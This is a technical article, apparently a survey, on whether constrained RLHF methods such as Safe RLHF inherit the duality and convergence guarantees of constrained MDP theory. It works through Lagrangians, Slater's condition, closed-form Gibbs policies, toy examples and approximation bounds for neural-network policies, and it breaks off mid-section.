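# Whether constrained RLHF inherits the guarantees of constrained MDP theory

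## The constrained problem that Safe RLHF sets

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) methods train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harm in its responses under a stated limit. Later papers build on *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Peking University. The group trained one network to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then trained a language model to raise the helpfulness score while holding the average harm score below a threshold. A number called the Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness. The training procedure raises the multiplier while the model is over the limit and lowers it once the model is under.

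The theory of constrained Markov decision processes (constrained MDPs) is older than language models. In a constrained MDP, a decision-maker maximizes one expected total while keeping others within limits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) lists electric grids, networking, robotics and finance among the applications. Theorems show that, under fairly mild conditions, searching for the right multiplier gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly, and that suitable procedures converge to a solution that meets the constraint. Papers on constrained RLHF cite these theorems or prove their own versions. Whether the theorems hold for a fine-tuned language model depends on what each one assumes and exactly how the problem is stated.

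### How RLHF trains a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and so assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this assignment of probabilities is called a policy, written π(y | x).

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the name and then continues with fragments of web metadata. RLHF is one of the methods that turn such a model into one that answers questions. Developers now combine it with fine-tuning on example answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

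The standard RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which applied it to GPT-3. The researchers first fine-tuned the pretrained model on labeler-written demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. They then had labelers compare several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on those comparisons. Finally, the language model generated responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), updated the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

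The comparisons become a score by way of an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has some underlying reward r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula gives two responses with equal rewards the same chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 raises that to 95%. Training sets the reward model's weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged. Although such a shift doesn't matter when a quantity is only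 being maximized, it does matter when the quantity has to stay below a threshold.

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a language model that optimizes hard against it can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before the reinforcement learning step. (Safe RLHF runs in several rounds, and each round takes the previous round's model as its reference.) With the penalty included, the objective is

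maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and over the responses the policy gives to them, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). A response that the trained model gives ten times as often as the reference model does contributes log 10, about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 it loses 0.23 from its score. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and infinite if the trained model gives any probability to a response the reference model could never produce. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

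### Text generation as a constrained decision process

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that moves from state to state by taking actions. To specify one, we need a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. A constrained MDP adds one or more cost functions c₁, …, c_m, each with its limit b₁, …, b_m. The expected total cost of a policy π is

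J_i(π) = E[c_i at step 0 + γ · c_i at step 1 + γ² · c_i at step 2 + …],

and π is feasible if J_i(π) ≤ b_i for every i. The task is to find, among the feasible policies, the one with the highest expected total reward. Paternain and colleagues write the constraints the other way up, as rewards that must stay above a floor, which amounts to a change of sign. Either way the limit applies to an expected total over a whole run. A single run may exceed it.

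Text generation fits this framework once we define the states. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. Each transition adds the chosen token to the end of the text, with no randomness. A run starts from a randomly drawn prompt and stops when the model emits an end-of-sequence token. Dai and colleagues assign the reward and cost of the complete response to its last token, and zero reward and zero cost to every earlier token. Only the KL penalty accrues token by token.

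The alternative is to treat the whole response as a single action. The model receives a prompt, chooses one response from a very large set of possible responses, and receives its scores, which ends the run. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a contextual bandit. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes RLHF in these terms because the discount factor is 1 and the full sequence receives a single score.

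The token-level and whole-response descriptions of the constrained problem agree. With γ = 1 and all reward and cost assigned at the last token, the total cost of a run is the cost of its response. The policies also correspond, because multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a response, and the chain rule splits any distribution over finished responses into next-token probabilities. PPO optimizes token by token, while statements of the constrained problem for language models mostly use whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction that RLHF treats its reward as a bandit's and then optimizes per token. The classical theory also differs slightly from the chatbot setting, because Paternain and colleagues assume runs that never end and a discount factor strictly below 1, whereas a chatbot's response ends.

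Safe RLHF in its original form covers single-turn conversations only, so one prompt and one response make up the entire run.

### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues start from the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and points out the legal risks, while another gives a complete, well-organized answer. An annotator asked for a single preference has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness without being told how. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators first mark each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

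The helpfulness rankings train the reward model in the usual way. The harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels together train the cost model. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone don't determine, so that a cost above zero means the response is unsafe.

A developer with separate reward and cost scores could pick a weight ν and maximize reward minus ν times cost, but it is hard to know which ν to pick. Paternain and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward relation between such a weight and the value that the final policy reaches on each requirement, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. If the developer sets a limit on cost instead, the algorithm can find the weight.

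The first version of the problem that Dai and colleagues write down is strict:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model gives.

This is a per-response constraint, and Safe RLHF drops it immediately because guaranteeing safety for all potential responses "is not straightforward using RL methods". Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also drop it, and they attribute the difficulty to neural networks, which would have to keep the cost of every possible response below zero. This is hard because a language model's output layer normally gives every token some probability, so nearly any string is a possible response. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model only on the strings it samples.

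In place of the strict version they put an expected constraint:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

Both expectations run over prompts and responses together. The developer chooses d, and the constraint requires the average cost to be at most −d, so a larger d is stricter. Dai and colleagues call this a surrogate objective and describe d as a control on the probability of harmful responses, but the formula limits the average cost, so a very safe response can offset a harmful one. With d = 0, any policy that satisfies the strict constraint also satisfies the average one, but a policy can satisfy the average constraint and still violate the strict one.

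The KL penalty is missing from both formulas. In Safe RLHF it enters only during training, where the algorithm charges half of it to the reward and half to the cost. Later work puts it into the problem from the start. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, do so, as do Du and colleagues and, more recently, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Writing τ for the limit (so τ = −d), their problem is

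maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

Dai and colleagues maximize over θ, the weights of a particular neural network. Chittepu and colleagues maximize over π, which can be any conditional distribution for which the KL divergence is well defined, whether or not a network could produce it. The objectives and constraints look alike, but the sets of candidates differ, and whether a duality theorem applies depends on that set.

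The expected-cost formulation remains in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard constrained RLHF objective and applies it to Pythia-70m, a very small language model, with reward and cost models that the Safe RLHF group released. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends it to several constraints at once, each with its own multiplier.

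### The Lagrangian and its dual

The standard way to handle a constraint is to turn it into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[c(x, y)] − τ),

with a multiplier λ ≥ 0. A policy that exceeds the limit pays λ for each unit of excess cost, and a policy with room to spare earns a credit at the same rate. Once λ is fixed the constraint is gone, and what remains is ordinary RLHF with r − λc as the reward. The best value that any policy can reach at that price is the dual function:

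g(λ) = the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies π.

If P is the best value of the original constrained problem, then g(λ) ≥ P for every λ ≥ 0. A policy that attains P satisfies the constraint, so the last term of its Lagrangian adds zero or more, and its Lagrangian is at least P. The maximum over all policies, g(λ), is therefore also at least P. This result, called weak duality, needs no assumptions about the reward, the cost or the model.

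Every λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound g(λ) on P, so let D be the lowest of these bounds. The difference D − P is the duality gap, and strong duality means that the gap is zero. Searching for D is attractive because g is always convex (as a maximum of functions linear in λ) and has only one variable per constraint, whereas the search for P runs over billions of weights. But each evaluation of g requires solving a full RLHF problem.

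A toy case shows what the gap measures. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses: a full answer with reward 1 and cost +1, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1. With no KL penalty and τ = 0, a policy is a single number p, the probability of answering. Its expected reward is p and its expected cost is 2p − 1, so the constraint allows p up to 1/2, and P = 1/2. The Lagrangian is p − λ(2p − 1). The best policy always answers when λ is below 1/2, for a value of 1 − λ, and always refuses when λ is above 1/2, for a value of λ. The dual function is the larger of these two values. Its minimum is 1/2, at λ = 1/2, so D = P and there is no gap.

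Now suppose that the model can only always answer or always refuse. Always refusing is the only option within the limit, so P falls to 0. The dual function doesn't change, because its maxima were already at these two extremes. D is still 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. The scores are the same as before, and the gap arises because the policies between the two extremes are no longer available.

The flexible version of the example has a lesson too. At λ = 1/2 every value of p has the same Lagrangian, including p = 1, which breaks the constraint. A zero gap and the right multiplier are therefore not enough to pick out an acceptable policy. (A KL penalty would remove the tie and leave a single best p, provided that the reference model gives both responses some probability.)

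The gap can also be understood as the difference between two orders of optimization. For a fixed policy that exceeds the limit, raising λ drives the Lagrangian down without bound, while for one that stays within the limit, the lowest value is at λ = 0 and equals the plain objective. Minimizing over λ for each policy and then maximizing over policies therefore gives back the constrained problem, with value P. The reverse order gives D. Dai and colleagues, who flip the signs, write the order that corresponds to P, though they call it the dual form, and Du and colleagues write the order that corresponds to D. When the gap is zero, both orders give the same value. In practice, training alternates small updates of the model and of λ, so it follows neither order exactly.

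Proofs of strong duality usually assume Slater's condition, which says that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare:

there is a policy π with E[c(x, y)] < τ.

The toy problem satisfies Slater's condition, since a policy of pure refusal has cost −1 and the limit is 0. With a limit of −1, the condition fails because pure refusal meets the limit exactly and no policy falls below it. If the objective also includes a KL penalty and the reference model sometimes answers, every finite multiplier leaves the answer some small probability, so none yields a policy within the limit. Chittepu and colleagues search for λ in a bounded interval because on an unbounded range the best value need not occur at any finite point. For language models, authors tend to assume Slater's condition without testing it. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that developers often know of a strictly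 feasible solution in advance.

### Four guarantees

A developer who trains a model this way, and who takes constrained MDP theory at its word, would hope for four guarantees.

1. There is no duality gap. D equals P when both range over the policies that the network can actually represent, so that the search for a multiplier gives up nothing.
2. Training converges. The alternating updates of the model and of λ settle on a solution of the constrained problem and do not circle around it.
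3. The policy that training returns meets the constraint. The model that the developer saves and deploys has E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ. Convergence does not settle this by itself, because a theorem may concern the average of many intermediate policies, or hold only in the limit of endless training.
4. True harm is low on the prompts that users send. In a textbook constrained MDP this comes free with the third guarantee, because the cost in the problem is the cost that matters and the starting states are the ones the agent will meet. In constrained RLHF the cost is a network's estimate, which Du and colleagues distinguish from an unknown true cost, and the expectation runs over the prompts used in training.

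## Proofs of strong duality when every policy is allowed

The first of the four guarantees, a duality gap of zero, is easiest to prove when a policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, whether or not a neural network could reproduce it. For this idealized case, Paternain and colleagues proved that a constrained MDP has no duality gap if its rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls the result standard and also cites a 1999 book by Eitan Altman for it.

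Textbook duality theorems cover convex problems. In a convex maximization problem, the average of two candidates scores at least as high as the average of their scores and satisfies every constraint that both satisfy. A constrained MDP isn't convex in the policy, so the proof can't apply these theorems directly.

### The proof for constrained MDPs

The detour is to describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The occupation measure of a policy is

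ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · (P(s, a at step 0) + γ · P(s, a at step 1) + γ² · P(s, a at step 2) + …),

where P(s, a at step t) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. The expected total reward is then

J_r(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) · (the sum over all s and a of r(s, a) · ρ(s, a)),

and the expected total cost has the same form with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ. Bounded rewards matter at this step, because they allow Paternain and colleagues to exchange the infinite sum over time with the average over runs.

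The set of occupation measures that policies can produce is convex, by a 1988 theorem of Vivek Borkar. Suppose an agent randomly picks a policy before the run starts, π₁ with probability μ and π₂ otherwise, and follows it throughout. Its occupation measure is μρ₁ + (1 − μ)ρ₂, where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the occupation measures of the two policies. A single policy can produce the same measure without the initial random choice if, in each state, it takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the state's total in the mixture.

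Now let v(t) be the highest expected reward that any policy can reach when the cost limit is t. This is the perturbation function, and for the actual limit b, v(b) = P. To show that v is concave, take two limits t₁ and t₂, let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies under them, and mix their occupation measures with weights μ and 1 − μ. By linearity, the mixed policy has an expected cost of at most μt₁ + (1 − μ)t₂ and an expected reward of exactly μv(t₁) + (1 − μ)v(t₂). The best policy under the mixed limit does at least as well, so

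v(μt₁ + (1 − μ)t₂) ≥ μ · v(t₁) + (1 − μ) · v(t₂).

If no policy can meet one of the two limits, v is minus infinity there and the inequality holds trivially.

Paternain and colleagues finish by citing the Fenchel-Moreau theorem, which turns a concave perturbation function and Slater's condition into strong duality. With a single constraint, the last step needs only a straight line. At any interior point of its range, a concave curve has a line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Slater's condition makes b an interior point, since some policies can meet a slightly stricter limit. Let λ* be the slope of the line at b. The slope can't be negative, because loosening a limit never lowers the best reward. So for every t,

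v(t) ≤ P + λ* · (t − b).

Any policy π has a reward of at most v(J_c(π)), where J_c(π) is its own expected cost. Putting J_c(π) in place of t and rearranging gives

J_r(π) − λ* · (J_c(π) − b) ≤ P.

The left side is the Lagrangian of π at λ*. It is at most P for every policy, so g(λ*) ≤ P. Weak duality gives g(λ*) ≥ P, so g(λ*) = P and the duality gap is zero.

Loosening the limit by a small amount ε therefore raises the attainable reward by about λ*ε, where λ* is the best multiplier. Ding and colleagues also bound λ*. If some policy undercuts the limit by a margin ξ, then λ* is at most the reward that this policy gives up, compared with P, divided by ξ. In the earlier toy problem without a KL penalty, refusal gives up a reward of 1/2 and undercuts the limit by 1, so the bound is 1/2, which equals λ*. A smaller margin gives a weaker bound, and λ* can be very large when the limit is barely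 attainable.

### Why a non-convex problem has no gap

Convexity in the token probabilities can fail even for a model that writes only two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. Let p be the probability that the first token is *a*, and q the probability that the second is *a* if the first was. The response *aa* has reward 1 and every other response has reward 0, so the expected reward is pq. This is 1 at p = q = 1 and 0 at p = q = 0, but only 1/4 at the midpoint p = q = 1/2, where a concave function would be at least 1/2.

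Likewise, the set of policies that satisfy the constraint need not be convex. Suppose that *aa* has a cost of 1 and that the limit on expected cost is 0.1. The policy with p = 1 and q = 0 and the policy with p = 0 and q = 1 never write *aa*, so both satisfy the constraint. Their midpoint writes it a quarter of the time, so its expected cost is 0.25, which exceeds the limit. Ding and colleagues prove with another small example that a constrained MDP can have both a non-concave objective and a non-convex set of feasible policies.

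Mixing occupation measures leads to a different midpoint. If half the runs follow the policy that always writes *aa* and half follow the policy that never writes *a*, the matching single policy has p = 1/2 and q = 1. Here q is 1 because every run that begins with *a* comes from the policy that always continues with *a*. The expected reward is 1/2, exactly the average of the two policies' rewards.

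*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives a geometric account of the same fact. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected cost and expected reward. The set of attainable points is convex, even though the map from policies to points is not linear. P and the dual function depend on the policies only through these points. Choosing a multiplier amounts to choosing the slope of a line and lowering the line until it touches the set. A gap can occur only where the line passes over a dent or a hole in the set. In the earlier example, where the model had to either always answer or always refuse, the set had just two points, one at cost 1 with reward 1 and the other at cost −1 with reward 0. The line through them crosses zero cost at a reward of 1/2, but no policy attained that point.

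The same paper shows that deterministic policies alone reach all of these points if the MDP is non-atomic, which means roughly that no single state has positive probability. Prompts are discrete, so a language model doesn't meet this condition exactly, but it comes close when there are many prompts. Given a thousand equally likely prompts like the one in the toy problem, a model could answer 500 and refuse the rest. Its average reward and cost would match those of a model that answers each prompt with probability 1/2.

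### Whole responses and a KL penalty

When constrained RLHF treats the whole response as one action, each run has a single step, and the occupation measure is the probability of the prompt times π(y | x). Expected reward and expected cost are therefore already linear in the policy, so the proof can work with the policy directly. Averaging two response distributions averages both quantities exactly.

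The KL penalty needs separate treatment because Paternain and colleagues assume rewards that are fixed functions of the state and action, whereas the penalty on a response depends on the policy's own probability of giving it. Their theorem as stated doesn't cover the penalized objective, but ordinary convex optimization does. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that the KL divergence is strictly convex in the response distribution, which makes the objective strictly concave. The constraint is linear apart from a constant, so Slater's condition gives strong duality. Strict concavity also makes the optimal policy unique. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, and Chittepu and colleagues argue the same way, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective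 Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* relies on this structure for several constraints.

The problem is convex in the probabilities of whole responses, but not in next-token probabilities, as the two-token model shows, or in a network's weights.

### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

The zero-gap theorem does not provide a way to compute a solution for general policies in a general MDP. Evaluating the dual function requires maximizing over all policies, a limitation Paternain and colleagues acknowledge. That maximization has an exact solution when the objective includes a KL penalty and each whole response is treated as a single action.

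Fix λ and write s(x, y) = r(x, y) − λc(x, y) for the net score of a response. The Lagrangian is then an average over prompts plus the constant λτ, so each prompt can be treated separately. For one prompt, the task is to maximize

E[s(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Consider the policy

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(s(x, y) / β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the average of exp(s(x, y) / β) over the reference model's responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

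s(x, y) = β · log(π_λ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z_λ(x).

Substitute this for s in the quantity to be maximized. The terms with π_ref cancel, and what remains is

β · log Z_λ(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions agree, so π_λ is the unique best choice and the maximum is β · log Z_λ(x). Averaging over prompts and adding back λτ gives the dual function in closed form:

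g(λ) = β · E[log Z_λ(x)] + λτ.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the same pair of formulas for any number of constraints, using the Donsker-Varadhan variational formula.

The policy π_λ, often called a Gibbs policy, is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. If two responses have equal reward but one has a cost 2 higher, then at λ = 1 and β = 1 the reweighting divides its odds against the other by e², or about 7.4. The dual function depends only on the reference model's responses and their scores, so some algorithms can compute the multiplier before any training.

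Chittepu and colleagues also work out the derivatives of g:

g′(λ) = τ − E[c(x, y)] and g″(λ) = E[Var(c(x, y))] / β,

where π_λ generates the responses and Var is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt. The second derivative is never negative, so raising the multiplier never raises the expected cost. If the cost at λ = 0 is already within the limit, the best multiplier is 0 and the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise g reaches its minimum where its slope is zero, at the multiplier for which the expected cost is exactly τ.

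This gives a more direct proof that the gap is zero. At the best multiplier λ*, the policy π_λ* meets the constraint, and the constraint term in its Lagrangian is zero (either the cost equals τ or the multiplier is 0), so its objective equals g(λ*). No policy within the limit can have a higher objective, since g(λ*) is an upper bound on P. So π_λ* is optimal and D = P. Zhang and colleagues state both that strong duality holds and that the optimal policy is the one that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*.

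The multiplier can fail to be unique, but only in unusual cases. For a single constraint, the uniqueness condition of Huang and colleagues fails only if the cost depends on the prompt alone, in which case no policy can change the expected cost.

### An example with two answers

Now add a KL penalty to the earlier toy problem, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives each response with probability 1/2. Call the full answer (reward 1, cost 1) A and the refusal (reward 0, cost −1) B. The limit on expected cost is still 0. The net scores are 1 − λ for A and λ for B, so

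π_λ(A) = e^(1−λ) / (e^(1−λ) + e^λ) and g(λ) = log((e^(1−λ) + e^λ) / 2).

Without the constraint, λ is 0 and A has probability e / (e + 1), or 0.731. The expected cost is 0.462, which is over the limit. Raising λ shifts probability to the refusal. The table also gives the results for the same problem without a KL penalty.

| λ | Probability of A | Expected cost | g(λ) | Expected cost, no KL penalty | g(λ), no KL penalty |
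|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.620 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.245 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.378 | −0.245 | 0.531 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.269 | −0.462 | 0.620 | −1 | 1 |

With the penalty, the dual function reaches its minimum of 0.5 at λ = 0.5, where the policy gives each response with probability 1/2. This policy has an expected reward of 0.5, an expected cost of 0, and a KL penalty of 0 because it matches the reference model. Its objective value is therefore 0.5. No policy within the limit does better, since the objective rises with the probability of A up to 0.731 and the limit caps that probability at 0.5. The primal value is thus also 0.5.

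Raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 allows A to have a probability of 0.55 and raises the objective from 0.5 to 0.545. This gain of 0.045 is close to the 0.05 predicted from the exchange rate (0.5 × 0.1).

The right multiplier depends on the reference model, even if the reward, the cost and the limit stay the same. Suppose the reference model gives A with probability 0.8 instead. Then λ = 0.5 leaves the probability of A at 0.8, far over the limit, and λ must rise to 1.19 to bring it down to 1/2. The primal and dual values still agree, at 0.277.

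At the optimum, half of the responses are still the answer with cost 1, offset by the refusals.

### Recovering a policy without the KL penalty

Without the penalty, every mixture of A and B in the earlier toy problem maximizes the Lagrangian at the best multiplier of 0.5, including the policy that always gives A and breaks the limit. Changing the multiplier doesn't help, because a smaller one makes "always A" the only maximizer and a larger one makes it "always B", which earns a reward of 0 when 0.5 is possible within the limit.

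Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a less artificial task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each permitted move with probability 1/2 solves the problem, but this policy is never the only maximizer of a weighted sum of the rewards. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, every location gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

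Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trace the problem to randomization. A constrained MDP often needs a random policy, while an MDP without constraints always has a deterministic optimal one. They also prove that every solution of the constrained problem maximizes the Lagrangian at the best multiplier. So when all the solutions are random, they tie with a deterministic policy that isn't a solution. The KL penalty makes recovery safe by guaranteeing a single maximizer. That maximizer is itself random, so it doesn't have to tie with a deterministic policy.

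How much the penalty helps in practice depends on β. In the two-answer example, suppose the multiplier is slightly too low, at 0.45 instead of 0.5. The expected cost is then 0.05 with β = 1 and 0.46 with β = 0.1. With β = 0.01 it is almost 1, so the model nearly always gives the harmful answer. Because β is in the denominator of the formula for g″, the expected cost can change faster with λ when the penalty is weaker. The exact theorem holds for every positive β, but when β is small, a small error in the multiplier can change the expected cost a lot.

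The constrained problem that Dai and colleagues state for Safe RLHF has no KL penalty, so in principle it has this defect. Their training procedure does include a penalty. It subtracts half of the penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost, which λ multiplies, so the total weight on the divergence during training is β(1 + λ)/2. If training converged to a positive λ, with the best policy for that λ and an average cost exactly at the limit, then by the argument above that policy would solve the constrained problem with a KL weight of β(1 + λ)/2. The developer chooses β, but this weight also depends on the final λ, so the developer doesn't know it until training ends.

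### Assumptions behind the proofs

The mildest assumption is that scores are bounded. Capping the length of prompts and responses guarantees this, because there are then finitely many of them, each with a finite score. Huang and colleagues also drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with the Safe RLHF group's cost model. The scores appeared bounded. Such a sample could miss rare extreme values, but the proof only requires that some bound exists.

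Strict feasibility is also plausible for ordinary limits. When every policy is allowed, Slater's condition only requires that the lowest available cost, averaged over prompts, be below τ. At τ = 0, having a refusal with negative cost for each prompt is enough. Latham and Moharrami give a test for the condition. They pick the response to each prompt that scores best on the constrained quantity, average these scores, subtract an allowance for estimation error, and compare the result with the required level. The allowance relies on the true scores being linear in known features, and they warn that it doesn't automatically apply to neural reward models.

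The reference model must also be able to produce the safe responses, since π_λ reweights its probabilities and can't make a zero probability positive. Latham and Moharrami assume that every response has positive probability, but that probability can be very small. Making a response nearly certain when the reference model gives it once in a million times incurs a KL penalty of about 13.8β.

The constraint must be an expectation, because the proofs use its linearity and a single multiplier for all prompts. Huang and colleagues require the trained model to beat the reference model's average safety score by a set margin. The same proof applies, because this only shifts the limit by a constant. Latham and Moharrami caution that the guarantee does not cover individual prompts and responses, or a change in the distribution of prompts. The proofs also take the scores as given, so they would hold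 even if the cost model had nothing to do with harm.

The assumption that every policy is allowed is the furthest from practice. A language model generates text one token at a time, and following π_λ exactly would require summing the reweighted probabilities of all possible continuations before each token. Chittepu and colleagues call this calculation intractable. Latham and Moharrami assume an oracle that supplies π_λ, and they describe exact evaluation as a substantial assumption for unrestricted language generation. A trained network can only approximate π_λ, and the duality gap over the policies it can represent may not be zero.

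## Proofs of approximate duality for neural-network policies

A network with a fixed number of weights can't produce every response distribution, so the zero-gap theorem does not cover it. Let P_θ be the best value that any setting of the weights θ can reach within the limit, g_θ(λ) the best value of the Lagrangian over the same settings, and D_θ the minimum of g_θ over λ ≥ 0. The first guarantee requires D_θ = P_θ. The theorems for networks show only that the relevant values differ by at most a constant times the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy, so the usefulness of the bound depends on the size of that error.

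### Gaps from missing policies

In the two-answer example without a KL penalty, a model that can only give A every time or B every time has P_θ = 0 and D_θ = 0.5, even though Slater's condition holds. The proof for unrestricted policies requires mixing two policies into a third, which this model cannot represent.

A developer could close the gap by keeping both models and choosing between them with a fair coin toss at the start of each conversation. The average reward is then 0.5 and the average cost is 0. Random choice also closes the gap for any finite collection of networks. Without a KL penalty, D_θ equals the best average reward achievable by choosing among the networks at random while meeting the limit on average. With one constraint, two networks are enough. One of them may break the limit every time it is used, as the model that always gives A does.

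A language model samples its tokens, so a single network can do much of this mixing itself. Suppose it can give A with probability 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The best setting within the limit is 0.4, so P_θ = 0.4. D_θ is still 0.5, so the gap shrinks to 0.1.

### The bound for near-universal networks

Paternain and colleagues call a family of networks ε-universal if, for every policy π, some setting of the weights gives a policy π_θ with

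‖π_θ(· | s) − π(· | s)‖₁ ≤ ε in every state s.

The left side adds up the absolute differences in probability over all actions. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 2 when no action has positive probability under both.

Small errors in each state can accumulate, because a wrong action leads to states that the intended policy would not have visited. Paternain and colleagues show that the occupation measures of the two policies differ by at most ε / (1 − γ) in the same norm, which is 100ε at γ = 0.99.

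Their theorem for networks is

P ≥ D_θ ≥ P − (B₀ + B · λ_ε) · ε / (1 − γ),

where P is the best value when every policy is allowed, B₀ bounds the size of the reward and B the size of the cost. The multiplier λ_ε is the best one for a stricter problem, whose limit is lower by Bε / (1 − γ).

The upper bound holds because a maximum over fewer policies can't be larger, so g_θ(λ) ≤ g(λ) for every λ and therefore D_θ ≤ D = P. For the lower bound, a network imitates the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at a given λ. Imitation lowers the Lagrangian by at most (B₀ + λB) · ε / (1 − γ), so g_θ(λ) is at least g(λ) minus that amount. The part of the loss proportional to λ has the same effect as tightening the limit, which is why λ_ε appears in the bound. The lower bound then follows from weak duality, g(λ_ε) ≥ P.

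The proof omits a factor of 1 / (1 − γ) in converting occupation measures back to total rewards. The printed bound is correct for totals multiplied by 1 − γ, but for unscaled totals the denominator should be (1 − γ)². The error matters less for a chatbot, whose response receives a single score at the end.

More importantly, the theorem compares D_θ with P, the optimum over all policies, not with P_θ. In the example with two policies, D_θ and P are both 0.5, but the only network policy within the limit earns 0. A developer who knows only that D_θ is close to P therefore cannot infer that any single network reaches that value.

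Paternain and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each multiplier, the duality gap vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. They then made groups of neighboring cells share one policy. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful route.

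They acknowledge that most parametrizations in the literature are not universal approximators of distributions, because the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. This limitation applies more to a robot choosing a steering angle than to a language model, which outputs a separate probability for every token.

### The duality gap for language models

Zhang and colleagues bound the gap between D_θ and P_θ themselves. They treat the whole response as one action and include the KL penalty. Their central assumption is that for every policy π there is one setting of the weights such that, on every prompt x,

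‖π_θ(· | x) − π(· | x)‖₁ ≤ ν and |KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)| ≤ ν.

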